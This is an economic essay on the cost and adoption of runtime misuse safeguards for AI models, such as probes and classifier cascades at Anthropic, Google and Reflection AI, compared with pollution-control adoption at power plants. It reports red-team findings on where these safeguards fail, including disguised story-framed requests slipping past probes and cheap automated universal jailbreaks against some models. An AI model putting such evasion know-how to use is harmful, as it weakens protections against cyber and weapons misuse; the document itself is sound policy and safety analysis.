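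Testers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, their 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but even if the rate hadn't changed, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The bounties and some of the questions had also changed between rounds. The results are good evidence that the cheaper system is at least as secure as the old one, and weaker evidence that it is more secure. Later in the year, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that well-resourced attackers could get past the classifiers on three Claude models while losing little of the models' ability.

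### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind uses a similar design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes for detecting cyberattack requests in the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above an upper one. It sends anything in between to a language model instructed to classify requests. The researchers cite the 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues as earlier work, and they compared their own probes with that study's moving-average probe.

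With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The cascade formula implies that the requests sent on to Flash accounted for about 2% of the cost of classifying everything with it. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the small gain in accuracy. The ranking also depends on Google's decision to count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

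Long inputs caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a few dozen, so averaging a probe's scores over the whole input dilutes the signal until it disappears. The percentages below show how four of the classifiers performed.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
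|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over the input | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, trained on short inputs | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Probe that Google selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but after training on short inputs it missed most of the long attacks. The probe that Google selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so harmless text elsewhere in the input can't lower the score. Using the highest average also gives longer inputs more chances to trigger a false alarm. One variant caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

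Google also tried training an attention probe directly on long inputs. The probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory and training cost 22 times as much. The new design nearly matched that miss rate when trained only on short inputs.

According to the paper, these techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. For the last column of the table, Google had a language model disguise each harmful request as part of a story. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these requests, about twice as many as Flash did. Google still used the findings when it added probes to Gemini products, and it can combine the probes with reviews of user accounts.

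### What another firm could copy

Anthropic and Google have published most of the designs: the cascade, the formulas for the probes, the training weights and the proportions for mixing the two scores. They also give practical advice. Cunningham and colleagues found, for example, that recomputing activations during training was faster than saving and reloading them.

Much of the data doesn't have to come from a developer's own users. Anthropic generated most of its training examples from written rules, and for the 2025 system it bought harmless examples from contractors instead of using its customers' conversations. It set thresholds so that the classifiers flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Other inputs are harder to get. The probe was trained on labels from a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model than most firms could train for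 the purpose. The 7,000 test exchanges came from bounty programmes. The first programme paid out $95,000 and the public demonstration $55,000, not counting staff costs. A small firm can't spread these fixed costs over much traffic.

Reflection AI, a much smaller developer than Anthropic or Google, has reproduced the approach. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, which its researchers published in November 2026, describes a probe for cyber misuse on the company's own model, Beam. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters, but the team trained it on more than a million labelled passages from some 52,000 conversations. About half of these conversations came from deployed systems, and the rest came from outside suppliers and an automated attacker the team built. Detection was still improving when the training data reached a million labels.

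With its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless but difficult conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model acting as a text classifier, caught 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only instructions. At a 1% setting, the probe's detection rate fell to 65%. At the 5% setting, the probe raised false alarms on 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, compared with 0.03% for Kimi K3. The probe is therefore better suited to a first stage of screening than to blocking requests on its own.

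The team also measured the probe's overhead on real hardware and found it was far larger than the arithmetic suggests. They served Beam on four graphics processors (GPUs). When the probe shared one of these with the model, output at 64 simultaneous users fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU was then about 20% lower than without the probe. A larger installation might need only one extra GPU for many more than four, but the team didn't test this.

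A firm that runs a small model has a further disadvantage. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models from five families. They measured the error E as the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful example below a random harmless one. In one of their tasks, telling true statements from false ones, the error with a million labels followed a simple law for the Qwen2.5 family:

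E = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters. The law gives an error of about 0.095 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.059 for one with 70 billion. Small models also need more labels. The smallest model in the family, with half a billion parameters, needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best possible score, while the largest, with 72 billion, needed 240. The same kind of law, with different constants, held for the other five tasks, which included detecting harmful requests and jailbreaks.

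Wu and Wei write that a new model also needs new labels, but developers may be able to reuse some existing ones. Reflection AI trained its probe partly on conversations from other models, by running the text through Beam and recording the activations. A shared library of labelled conversations could therefore save many developers work, though each would still have to train and test its own probe. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that one type of probe blocked none of 100 fluently worded harmful prompts on one model and 49% of them on another.

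Reading a very large model's activations while it is in use takes substantial engineering, as Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes for Kimi K2 Thinking. According to the Reflection AI paper, Goodfire had put probes into an inference engine for Kimi K3 by October 2026 but hadn't released the code. Reflection AI has published instructions for adding probes to two widely used engines.

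Some checks remain expensive even for the largest laboratories. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, notes that when outside customers use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors all of its tool use for signs that the model itself is misbehaving, and acknowledges that the computing cost is significant. A cascade saves money only if the operator lets most traffic skip the expensive check.

A company that reaches its model through a supplier's API can't use a probe, but it can build a cascade from two guard models that read text. If the smaller guard costs a third as much as the larger one and passes a tenth of traffic to it, the company saves 57% of the cost of running the larger guard on everything. A nearly free probe that passed on 5.5% of traffic would save 94.5%.

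The probe could make a guard much cheaper to run for a company that hosts small models. A guard as large as the model it protects adds about 100% to the computation if it checks all traffic. If a probe as selective as Anthropic's screened the traffic first, the guard would add 5.5%. If a weaker probe on a small model had to pass a fifth of traffic to the guard to catch the same attacks, the guard would add 20%, plus whatever computation the probe needs on the company's hardware.

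## How cost enters the decision to adopt

Even when a probe makes a guard model much cheaper to run, a company still compares the remaining cost with what it gains from the safeguard. Economists describe such choices with a threshold model, in which a firm adopts a technology once the benefit to the firm exceeds the price.

### The threshold model

Popp (2006), in *Exploring Links Between Innovation and Diffusion*, sets out the model for coal-fired power plants in the United States, which had to decide whether to install equipment that cuts their emissions of nitrogen oxides. Installing it is profitable if

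G − P ≥ 0

G is the present value of everything the firm itself will gain from the equipment, and P is the price. G includes cleaner air for people downwind only if a law, a customer or the owner's conscience gives the firm a reason to value it. Popp treats the benefit to power plants as compliance with regulation. AI developers are in a similar position, since most victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon would have no connection to the company whose model helped the attacker.

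The model's second condition is that waiting must not be more profitable than buying now. Suppose a safeguard would bring a company $300,000 a year after running costs. Building it costs $1 million today, but the company expects better free tools to lower that to $400,000 within a year. The safeguard would pay for itself in under four years, so the first condition holds. But waiting a year would save the company $600,000 and lose it only $300,000, so it waits. The figures in this example and the next are illustrative. Popp cites survey evidence from 1994 that firms put off adopting a technology when they expect it to improve quickly.

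The computing cost of Anthropic's classifiers fell by more than 95% in about a year, so a developer that held off on adopting classifiers in 2025 may have been waiting for them to get cheaper. But waiting saves money only on costs that a firm can't recover, such as building and testing its own classifier. A firm that rents a guard model by the token gains nothing by waiting, because it can switch whenever a cheaper one appears.

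Firms differ in G, their benefit from adopting, so they adopt at different times. Those with the highest G adopt first, and others follow as the price falls or their own G rises. Economists call this the rank effect. A price cut brings in the firms whose G lies between the new price and the old one, so even a very large cut brings in no firms if none are in that range.

### What a developer gains from a safeguard

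Part of G is protection from lawsuits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Under this standard, a safeguard prevents some incidents and is evidence of care when one happens anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on liability but doubts that it is enough on its own. One reason is that liability works worst for the largest harms. A company with $50 million in assets can lose at most $50 million, whether an attack does $100 million of damage or $100 billion.

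Customers differ in whether they want safeguards. A school that buys a tutoring service may insist on strict filters, which adds to G, while a penetration-testing firm may leave because of them, which adds to P.

A good reputation can also help a company recruit. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance.

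Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening of trading after the company announced a delay for safety and security reasons. Investors may have liked the caution, but the rise could also have come from rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough that had circulated over the same weekend, and one morning's trading is too little evidence to tell which.

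Some developers have also made public commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter protections once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability, or when the company can't yet show that the model is far enough below them. Other leading companies then released their own versions, all of them voluntary, according to the May 2025 forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. A voluntary commitment adds to G only as much as the company would lose by breaking or rewriting it.

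Finally, some owners and employees care about the harm itself. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, valuable employees who might quit can get a developer to accept safety measures up to some total cost, and if they choose well, they will ask for the measures that reduce risk most per dollar. A safeguard with a 1% overhead does well in such bargaining. Companies do lose people over safety, and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months.

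When the pressure on a developer comes from people who can't easily judge which safeguards work, Redwood Research argues, the developer will choose whatever satisfies those people, and it matters more whether a measure is easy to understand and verify. Redwood's essay is mainly about AI systems that escape human control, but the argument applies equally to misuse. A company gets little public credit for halving the number of attacks its classifier misses if nobody outside the company can measure the miss rate.

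### Four firms and two prices

In this example, benefits and costs are in dollars per $100 that a firm spends on serving its model, and G is the firm's benefit from adopting a safeguard. Firm A has a G of 30, perhaps because it has made strong public commitments and would lose staff if it broke them. Firm B sells to cautious businesses and has a G of 5. Firm C hosts cheap models, has a customer who occasionally asks about safety, and has a G of 0.5. Firm D has a G of 0.

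Each cell shows a firm's net gain from adopting a safeguard, and the firm adopts if the number is positive. The two prices, $23.70 and $1, are the overheads of Anthropic's classifiers in early 2025 and in 2026. The last two columns add a rule under which a firm without a safeguard can expect to pay $2 in penalties. Avoiding the penalty is a benefit of adopting, so the rule raises every firm's G by 2.

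| Firm | G | P = 23.7, no rule | P = 1, no rule | P = 23.7, with rule | P = 1, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 6.3 | 29 | 8.3 | 31 |
| B | 5 | −18.7 | 4 | −16.7 | 6 |
| C | 0.5 | −23.2 | −0.5 | −21.2 | 1.5 |
| D | 0 | −23.7 | −1 | −21.7 | 1 |
| Firms that adopt | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

If only the price falls, Firm B is the one new adopter. The rule without the lower price produces no new adopters, because B, C and D would all rather pay $2 in penalties than $23.70 for a safeguard. With both the lower price and the rule, all four firms adopt.

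A regulator could in principle get the same result with an expensive safeguard by setting a larger fine. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If that chance is 10% and the safeguard costs $1 for every $100 Firm D spends on serving its model, a fine of just over $10 per $100 is enough to make the firm adopt it. If the safeguard costs $23.70, the fine has to exceed $237, which is more than twice the firm's serving cost. Many firms couldn't pay such a fine and few legislatures would agree to it, so a rule is easier to enforce when safeguards are cheap.

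A rule can also get firms to adopt a safeguard when a lower price can't. At a price of $0.40, Firm C would adopt without any rule, but Firm D would not adopt at any price above zero because it has no reason to want a safeguard.

The example overstates the effect of cheap computation because it leaves out the other costs. Suppose that setting up the safeguard and losing customers to false refusals cost each firm a further $5 per $100 of serving cost. At the low computing price, the total is $6. Firm B, with a G of 5, now adopts the safeguard only if there is a rule, and C and D prefer to pay the penalty even then. This version is probably more realistic for small firms, for which computation was already a minor part of the total.

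### When the frontier developers adopted

The largest developers offer a first test of the model, because they have published some dates and costs.

| Date | Developer | What it reported | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Real-time classifiers on Claude Opus 4, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Moderate"; an estimate from early 2025 for a similar system was 23.7% of serving cost |
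| October 2025 | OpenAI | Fast classifiers followed by a reasoning model, in products including GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | Up to 16% of total compute in some launches |
| January 2026 | Google | Probes against cyberattack misuse, in production | Small; a cascade using such a probe cost about 1/50 as much as having Gemini 2.5 Flash check everything |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | A new system that combines a probe and a classifier | About 1% of serving cost |

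Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted runtime safeguards before the cost fell. OpenAI's spending on checks probably peaked at about $19 per $100 of serving cost, so both companies resembled Firm A. The 23.7% figure is only a rough guide to Anthropic's cost, because the company estimated it for a model in a smaller class than Opus 4.

Anthropic said it adopted the stricter protections, known as ASL-3, for Opus 4 because of a commitment it had made. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company says it had not determined whether the model was capable enough to require them, but applied them anyway, partly to gain practice before they became necessary. In the full report on the decision, Anthropic said it might turn the measures off if the model proved to be below the threshold.

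These two companies adopted safeguards before they made the large savings. That order makes sense, because only a developer that already pays $23.70 for a safeguard can save $22.70 by redesigning it. Anthropic did the redesign and published the method, so other firms can now use it without first paying the high price.

The timing of Google's adoption fits the pattern of a firm that adopts a safeguard when the price is low, but it can't show whether a falling P or a rising G led Google to adopt. In the same month that Anthropic announced its 1% system, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reported that the probes were in production. Models also became much better at hacking over this period, and a more dangerous model raises G, so Google might have added a cyber safeguard in 2026 even at the old price.

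A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe a developer's G directly, so an economist can always explain an adoption afterwards by saying that G must have been high. The model can be tested only when something changes. If the price drops and G stays the same, firms near the threshold should adopt. Popp's statistical work on power plants tests that prediction with far more cases than the AI industry can supply.

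### Weak safeguards at well-funded companies

By the summer of 2026, the cheap designs had been public for half a year, and a developer with billions of dollars could easily afford them. Yet not all the large developers were well protected, which suggests that computing cost was not the main obstacle.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, tested four leading models under identical conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. They then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model, defined as one that works on over 75% of a domain's harmful requests.

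| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for one that worked in every domain tested; $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably over $14,000 |

FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against Grok and Gemini. Some used components from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes. Every weakness was to a known class of attack that another developer already defended against in production. FAR.AI concludes that security today depends on what developers choose to do, not on the limits of technology.

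The dollar figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with one toolkit. An expert who learns from each attempt could do better, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold. A result above $14,000 doesn't mean that a model is secure, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports successful attacks on three Claude models. FAR.AI has also worked for some of the companies it ranks. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it tested GPT-5 with OpenAI and helped improve that model's safeguards. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold under identical conditions is too large for these reservations to explain.

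Google's result is the more instructive of the two because Google had already adopted a safeguard. The threshold model treats adoption as a yes-or-no decision, but a developer also decides which domains to cover, how readily the classifier should flag a request and how often to retrain it. The probes Google described, for example, check for cyberattack requests. Depending on these choices, a company can run an inexpensive probe and still be easy to attack.

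If computation didn't hold these companies back, the remaining explanations are other costs and a low G. One likely cost is false refusals. In *RefusalBench*, xAI's Grok 4.20 refused far fewer harmless protein-design requests than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 did. *RefusalBench* tested earlier models than FAR.AI did, and resisting jailbreaks doesn't necessarily require refusing so many harmless requests. Still, a company that wants few complaints from biologists has a reason to keep its filters loose. Another likely cost is engineering time. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, which a developer can't replace by copying a formula for a probe.

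Competition may raise these costs for a company that is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Popp could leave out such effects because most power plants face little competition in the areas they serve. An AI developer that loses three weeks to testing, or a tenth of its security customers to false refusals, may permanently lose business to a rival. Because the experiment is a game, it can't establish why xAI or Google made their decisions, and Google is not far behind its competitors.

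Publishing a ranking is an attempt to raise G. FAR.AI released its leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a set of attacks that a frontier model should withstand because other developers' models already do. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI services. Customers and journalists can now compare companies' safeguards, which they previously had to take on trust. A developer under pressure from a ranking may still defend against the listed attacks and neglect others, which is the weakness Redwood Research describes. FAR.AI kept some attacks secret, which should make that strategy less effective.

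### Releases held back for better classifiers

In November 2026, Anthropic made a decision that shows how small a part computation now plays in its costs. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that they did not meet the standard it thought more capable models needed. (The delay of at least six weeks in the same announcement is a separate measure. According to Nolan, it applies to the training of the next model.)

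A delay of this kind can easily cost more than running the classifier. If a new model would bring in an extra $50 of profit a year for every $100 the developer spends on serving, a four-week delay would cost almost $4. Running a safeguard that adds 1% to serving costs would cost $1 for the whole year. Amodei describes the delays as costly but gives no amount.

The pause also differs from what Anthropic did in June, when it launched Fable 5 with a crude biology block and refined the block later. Amodei doesn't explain why the company didn't take the same approach again. Perhaps the classifiers were missing harmful requests as well as blocking harmless ones, or a block broad enough to be safe would have made the new models too frustrating to sell.

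In the threshold model, Anthropic's G was high enough to justify giving up revenue, at least for a while. Amodei said the company doesn't intend to do this alone indefinitely, and asked for legislation that would also bind its competitors. The pause also leaves open what will happen when the classifiers improve, because Anthropic will then release more capable models.

### Whether cheaper safety leads to riskier models

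People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Economists call this risk compensation, and several researchers have asked whether it applies to AI.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. If the states are holding back from the riskiest versions, making those versions safer tempts the states to deploy them, which can shrink or even reverse the benefit of the safety improvement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a related result for competing AI companies. In its model, two firms can go on racing forever when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high.

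The effect doesn't even require a competitor. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post, gives a simple model of a single developer that chooses how capable a model to release. Let M be the model's capability and S the level of safety work. The chance of avoiding a disaster is e^(−M/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety. The developer maximises

e^(−M/S) × (M + k)

where k is how much better it considers releasing nothing than causing a disaster. Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives the best choice, M = S − k.

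If k = 1 and S = 2, the developer releases a model with M = 1, and the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If safety work then doubles S to 4, the developer releases a model with M = 3, and the chance falls to e^(−0.75), or 47%, so the safety work has made a disaster more likely. This result depends on the formula chosen for the risk, and the post makes no claim about how large the effect is for AI.

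Now suppose that M = 1 is the most capable model the developer knows how to build. When S rises from 2 to 4, the developer would like to release a stronger model but has none. It releases the same one, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 61% to e^(−0.25), or 78%. A developer can compensate for a rise in S only if it has been holding back a stronger model.

This is also the main reply to the objection. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model of competing AI companies that Robert Trager, one of the researchers behind *Safety Not Guaranteed*, developed with colleagues. In this model, safety improvements always reduce risk if companies are operating at the limit of performance. If companies are holding back, small improvements may achieve little, and total safety rises only when an improvement is large enough for them to reach that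 limit. Modeling Cooperation adds that risk compensation usually cancels only part of a safety technology's benefit, as with seat belts. A net increase in risk requires two restrictive assumptions, and the group considers it highly unlikely in practice.

Anthropic is clearly holding something back, so some compensation is likely there. Without the extra safeguards on Fable 5, for example, the company would presumably have limited access to the model or delayed its release. Whether the public is safer depends on how many attacks succeed and how much damage each one does. If a new model doubles the damage a successful attacker can do, the classifiers have to cut the number of successful attacks by more than half for the total risk to fall. No published figures allow that calculation for a real model.

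A company that already sells a capable model with weak protection has much less room to offset better safeguards by taking more risk. Better safeguards on Grok 4.5, for example, would mostly have made it harder to misuse. Safeguards therefore reduce risk most reliably at the companies that show the least restraint. But those companies also tend to have a low G, so they are the least likely to adopt a safeguard just because it has become cheap.

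## Whether cheaper pollution controls were adopted without a rule

Power plant owners, like AI developers, bear the cost of protection that mostly benefits others. Economists have many years of records showing which pollution controls coal-fired plants installed and when, so they can compare the effect of cheaper equipment with the effect of a legal requirement.

### Abatement cost curves

An abatement cost curve shows the cost of each additional unit of pollution reduction, starting with the cheapest. Suppose a plant emits 1,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and acid rain, and its engineers find three ways to reduce these emissions. The figures are illustrative. The last column gives the costs after an invention makes the third method cheaper.

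| Step | Tons removed | Cost per ton | Cost per ton after the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better burners | 350 | $300 | $300 |
| A second air supply above the burners | 150 | $800 | $800 |
| Chemical treatment of the exhaust | 400 | $2,000 | $900 |

On a graph, the curve looks like a staircase. The width of each step is the number of tons removed, and the height is the cost per ton.

If the government taxes emissions at $1,000 a ton, the plant takes every step that costs less than that per ton removed. At the old prices, it installs the burners and the air supply, which remove 500 tons for $225,000, and pays $500,000 in tax on the other 500 tons. If the government instead limits the plant's emissions to 300 tons, the plant has to remove 700. It installs the same equipment and treats enough exhaust to remove another 200 tons, for a total of $625,000.

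The invention lowers the cost of the third step from $2,000 to $900. The taxed plant now treats its exhaust and removes 900 tons instead of 500. The plant with a limit still removes 700 tons, but its bill falls to $405,000. A plant with neither a tax nor a limit removes nothing at either price, because every step costs money and earns it nothing, so its benefit from adopting is zero in the threshold model.

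The example also shows why economists often prefer taxes to limits when technology is improving. A tax gives the plant a financial reason to use the invention to cut pollution further, while a limit only lets it save money on the cuts already required. *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments* (Requate, 2005) surveyed the research and concluded that in competitive markets, market-based instruments such as taxes and tradable permits usually do better than direct commands at encouraging firms to adopt and develop better technology.

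Abatement cost curves usually rely on engineers' estimates, which tend to leave out managers' time, lost production and the risk that the equipment won't work. Curves for saving energy often begin with steps that would save more money than they cost. If the estimates were complete, firms should already have taken those steps.

Each step also changes the cost per ton of the steps after it. Equipment that removes 80% of the gas takes out 800 tons if the plant installs it alone, but only 400 if the burners and air supply have already halved emissions. The equipment is somewhat cheaper in the second case because it needs less catalyst, but its cost probably doesn't fall by half, so the cost per ton rises. A cost curve that combines separate estimates for each step will therefore be wrong.

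A single cost for each step also leaves out differences between plants. For example, sulphur in coal shortens the life of the catalyst, so the same equipment costs more to run at a plant that burns high-sulphur coal.

Finally, a curve describes one moment, but a buyer's choice today can affect what they buy later. Armitage (2022), in *Technology Adoption and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, studied American efficiency standards that removed most traditional light bulbs from the market starting in 2012. Many people bought halogen bulbs, an improved version of the old technology, and some bought compact fluorescents. In Armitage's simulations, delaying the standards until 2018 would have increased sales of the more efficient LED bulbs by roughly a third. The early standards were still better for the environment overall because they saved energy in the meantime.

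### Experience curves for scrubbers and catalytic reduction

An abatement cost curve doesn't explain why a technology gets cheaper. Engineers often describe that process with an experience curve, which relates cost to the total amount built so far:

y = a × x^(−b)

Here y is the cost of the latest unit, x is the cumulative capacity installed, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from data. Each time capacity doubles, the cost falls by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate.

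*Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2004) estimates these curves for the two most expensive pollution controls at coal plants, scrubbers and selective catalytic reduction. Scrubbers pass the exhaust through a limestone mixture that captures sulphur dioxide. Selective catalytic reduction injects ammonia, which reacts with nitrogen oxides on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. A companion paper, *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis* (Rubin, Taylor and colleagues, 2004), gives the starting costs in 1997 dollars. *Technology Innovations and Experience Curves for Nitrogen Oxides Control Technologies* (Yeh, Rubin and colleagues, 2005) gives new estimates for catalytic reduction.

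| | Scrubbers | Catalytic reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost at the start of the series | $254 per kilowatt (1976) | $105 per kilowatt (1983) |
| Fall in capital cost per doubling | 11% | 12% (14% in the 2005 paper) |
| Fall in expected running cost per doubling | 22% | 28% (42% in the 2005 paper) |

If the cost of catalytic reduction falls 12% with each doubling of capacity, a sixteen-fold increase in capacity lowers it from $105 to $63 per kilowatt, or from about $52 million to $31 million for a 500-megawatt plant.

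The researchers compared the cost of the same job at different dates. For scrubbers, this meant removing 90% of the sulphur dioxide from a 500-megawatt plant burning high-sulphur coal. They took the costs from engineering studies and used a computer model to adjust for small differences between the plants. The capital costs are fairly reliable because engineers could check the estimates against plants that companies had built, but there are few data points.

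The running costs are weaker evidence because they are forecasts. Early studies of catalytic reduction used a catalyst life of one year, because manufacturers guaranteed no more than that. Catalysts lasted much longer, so part of the fall in running costs comes from correcting that pessimistic assumption. Rubin and colleagues call their 28% an upper bound at best, which is a reason to doubt the 42% as well.

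Some of the savings were real. The price of catalyst in the United States fell from $830 to $220 per cubic foot between 1987 and 2000, with no matching fall in the price of the metals in it. Yeh and colleagues attribute the lower capital cost to better catalysts, improved plant designs and competition between manufacturers.

New equipment sometimes gets more expensive at first, as engineers fix problems that appear only in use. Neither cost series shows such a rise, though one could be missing from the scrubber series, which begins in 1976, several years after Japanese plants installed the first modern scrubbers. The cost of catalytic reduction fell more slowly at first than the formula predicts. Yeh and colleagues think this is because American engineers had no experience with the technology and specified cautious, expensive designs for high-sulphur coal.

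Regulation determined where companies installed the equipment. Japan introduced strict limits on nitrogen oxides in the 1970s, and a coal plant there first used catalytic reduction in 1980. Germany tightened its limits in 1984, and German plants adopted the technology widely within a few years. The United States had weak limits that plants could meet with better burners, and no American coal plant installed catalytic reduction until 1993. After the United States set stricter rules with a 2004 deadline, forecasters expected American capacity fitted with the equipment to grow to about 100 gigawatts, more than in all other countries combined.

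American plants went 13 years without a pollution control that worked in Japan and was getting cheaper. Yeh and colleagues give the lack of strict rules as one main reason, along with forecasts of high cost and worries about American coal. Strict rules might have eased those worries sooner by giving someone a reason to resolve them.

Rules also led to much of the invention that lowered the cost of pollution controls. American patents on controlling nitrogen oxides from power plants and other stationary sources rose from fewer than 10 a year before 1970 to about 100 a year between 1971 and 1984. Japanese inventors were most active from 1974 to 1980 and German inventors from 1982 to 1992, each around the time of their own country's strict rules. Pollution controls were thus usually installed after a rule was made, and became cheaper after that.

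Anthropic cut the overhead of its safeguards from 23.7% to 1% in about a year, before most other companies had adopted any. At the rate for pollution controls, where costs fell 12% with each doubling of capacity, a reduction that large would take about 25 doublings. The closest parallel is American power plants in the early 1990s, which could buy equipment that other countries had already developed.

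### Popp's study of nitrogen-oxide controls

Popp studied these American plants using data from 1990 to 2002 on 996 coal-fired boilers. The data come mainly from a federal survey that records each boiler's fuel, emission limits and pollution controls. Popp analysed boilers rather than whole plants because a plant's boilers can differ in age and face different rules.

The boilers' owners could choose between two kinds of control. Combustion modification, which changes how the coal burns so that less nitrogen oxide forms, is relatively cheap and cuts emissions by 30–40%. The share of boilers with it rose from 16% in 1990 to 76% in 2002. Post-combustion treatment removes nitrogen oxide from the exhaust. Its more effective version, catalytic reduction, cuts emissions by up to 80–90% but costs more. No boiler in the data had post-combustion treatment in 1990, and fewer than 10% had it by 2002.

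Popp had no direct data on prices, which vary from boiler to boiler, and measured technical progress with patents instead. For each kind of control, Popp added up the relevant patents from previous years into a stock of knowledge:

K_t = Σ e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s+1))) × PAT_(t−s)

PAT_(t−s) is the number of successful patent applications s years before year t. The term e^(−0.1s) gives old patents less weight as they become obsolete, and the term in brackets gives new patents less weight because knowledge takes time to spread. A patent has a weight of 0.22 in the year of its application, 0.48 four years later and 0.13 after twenty years.

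Stricter American rules could have led to more American patents, which would make it hard to separate the effects of the two. For the years from 1990 on, Popp therefore replaced the actual number of American patents with a number predicted from regulations, earlier foreign patents and a time trend.

The study then estimates a hazard model, which gives the chance that a boiler without a particular control will get it in a given year:

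h = h₀ × exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …)

The baseline chance of adoption is h₀. Each X is a characteristic of the boiler or its situation, such as its size, the rules that apply to it or the stock of knowledge, and each β measures its effect. In the simplest model of post-combustion treatment, a reference boiler from the 1960s, outside the regional programmes, has about a 0.2% chance of adoption a year. The coefficient for the strict programme in the north-eastern states is 3.5, so being in that programme multiplies the chance by e^3.5, or about 33, to about 6.6% a year.

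The table shows how various factors changed the rate of adoption across the models.

| Factor | Combustion modification | Post-combustion treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Strict north-eastern programme | About 2 times as likely | 25 to 40 times |
| Later programme covering 22 eastern states | About 2 times | About 6 times |
| A limit on emissions per unit of fuel | About 6 times | No significant effect |
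| One year of technical progress | Under 1% more likely | 9% in simple models, over 20% in fuller ones |
| Each other boiler the owner had already equipped | 4% | 22–36% |
| 10% higher revenue for the owner | No significant effect | About 4% |

Regulation had the largest effect. The north-eastern programme multiplied adoption by at least 25. Growth of 9% a year for all twelve years would nearly triple adoption, and growth of 20% a year would multiply it by about nine.

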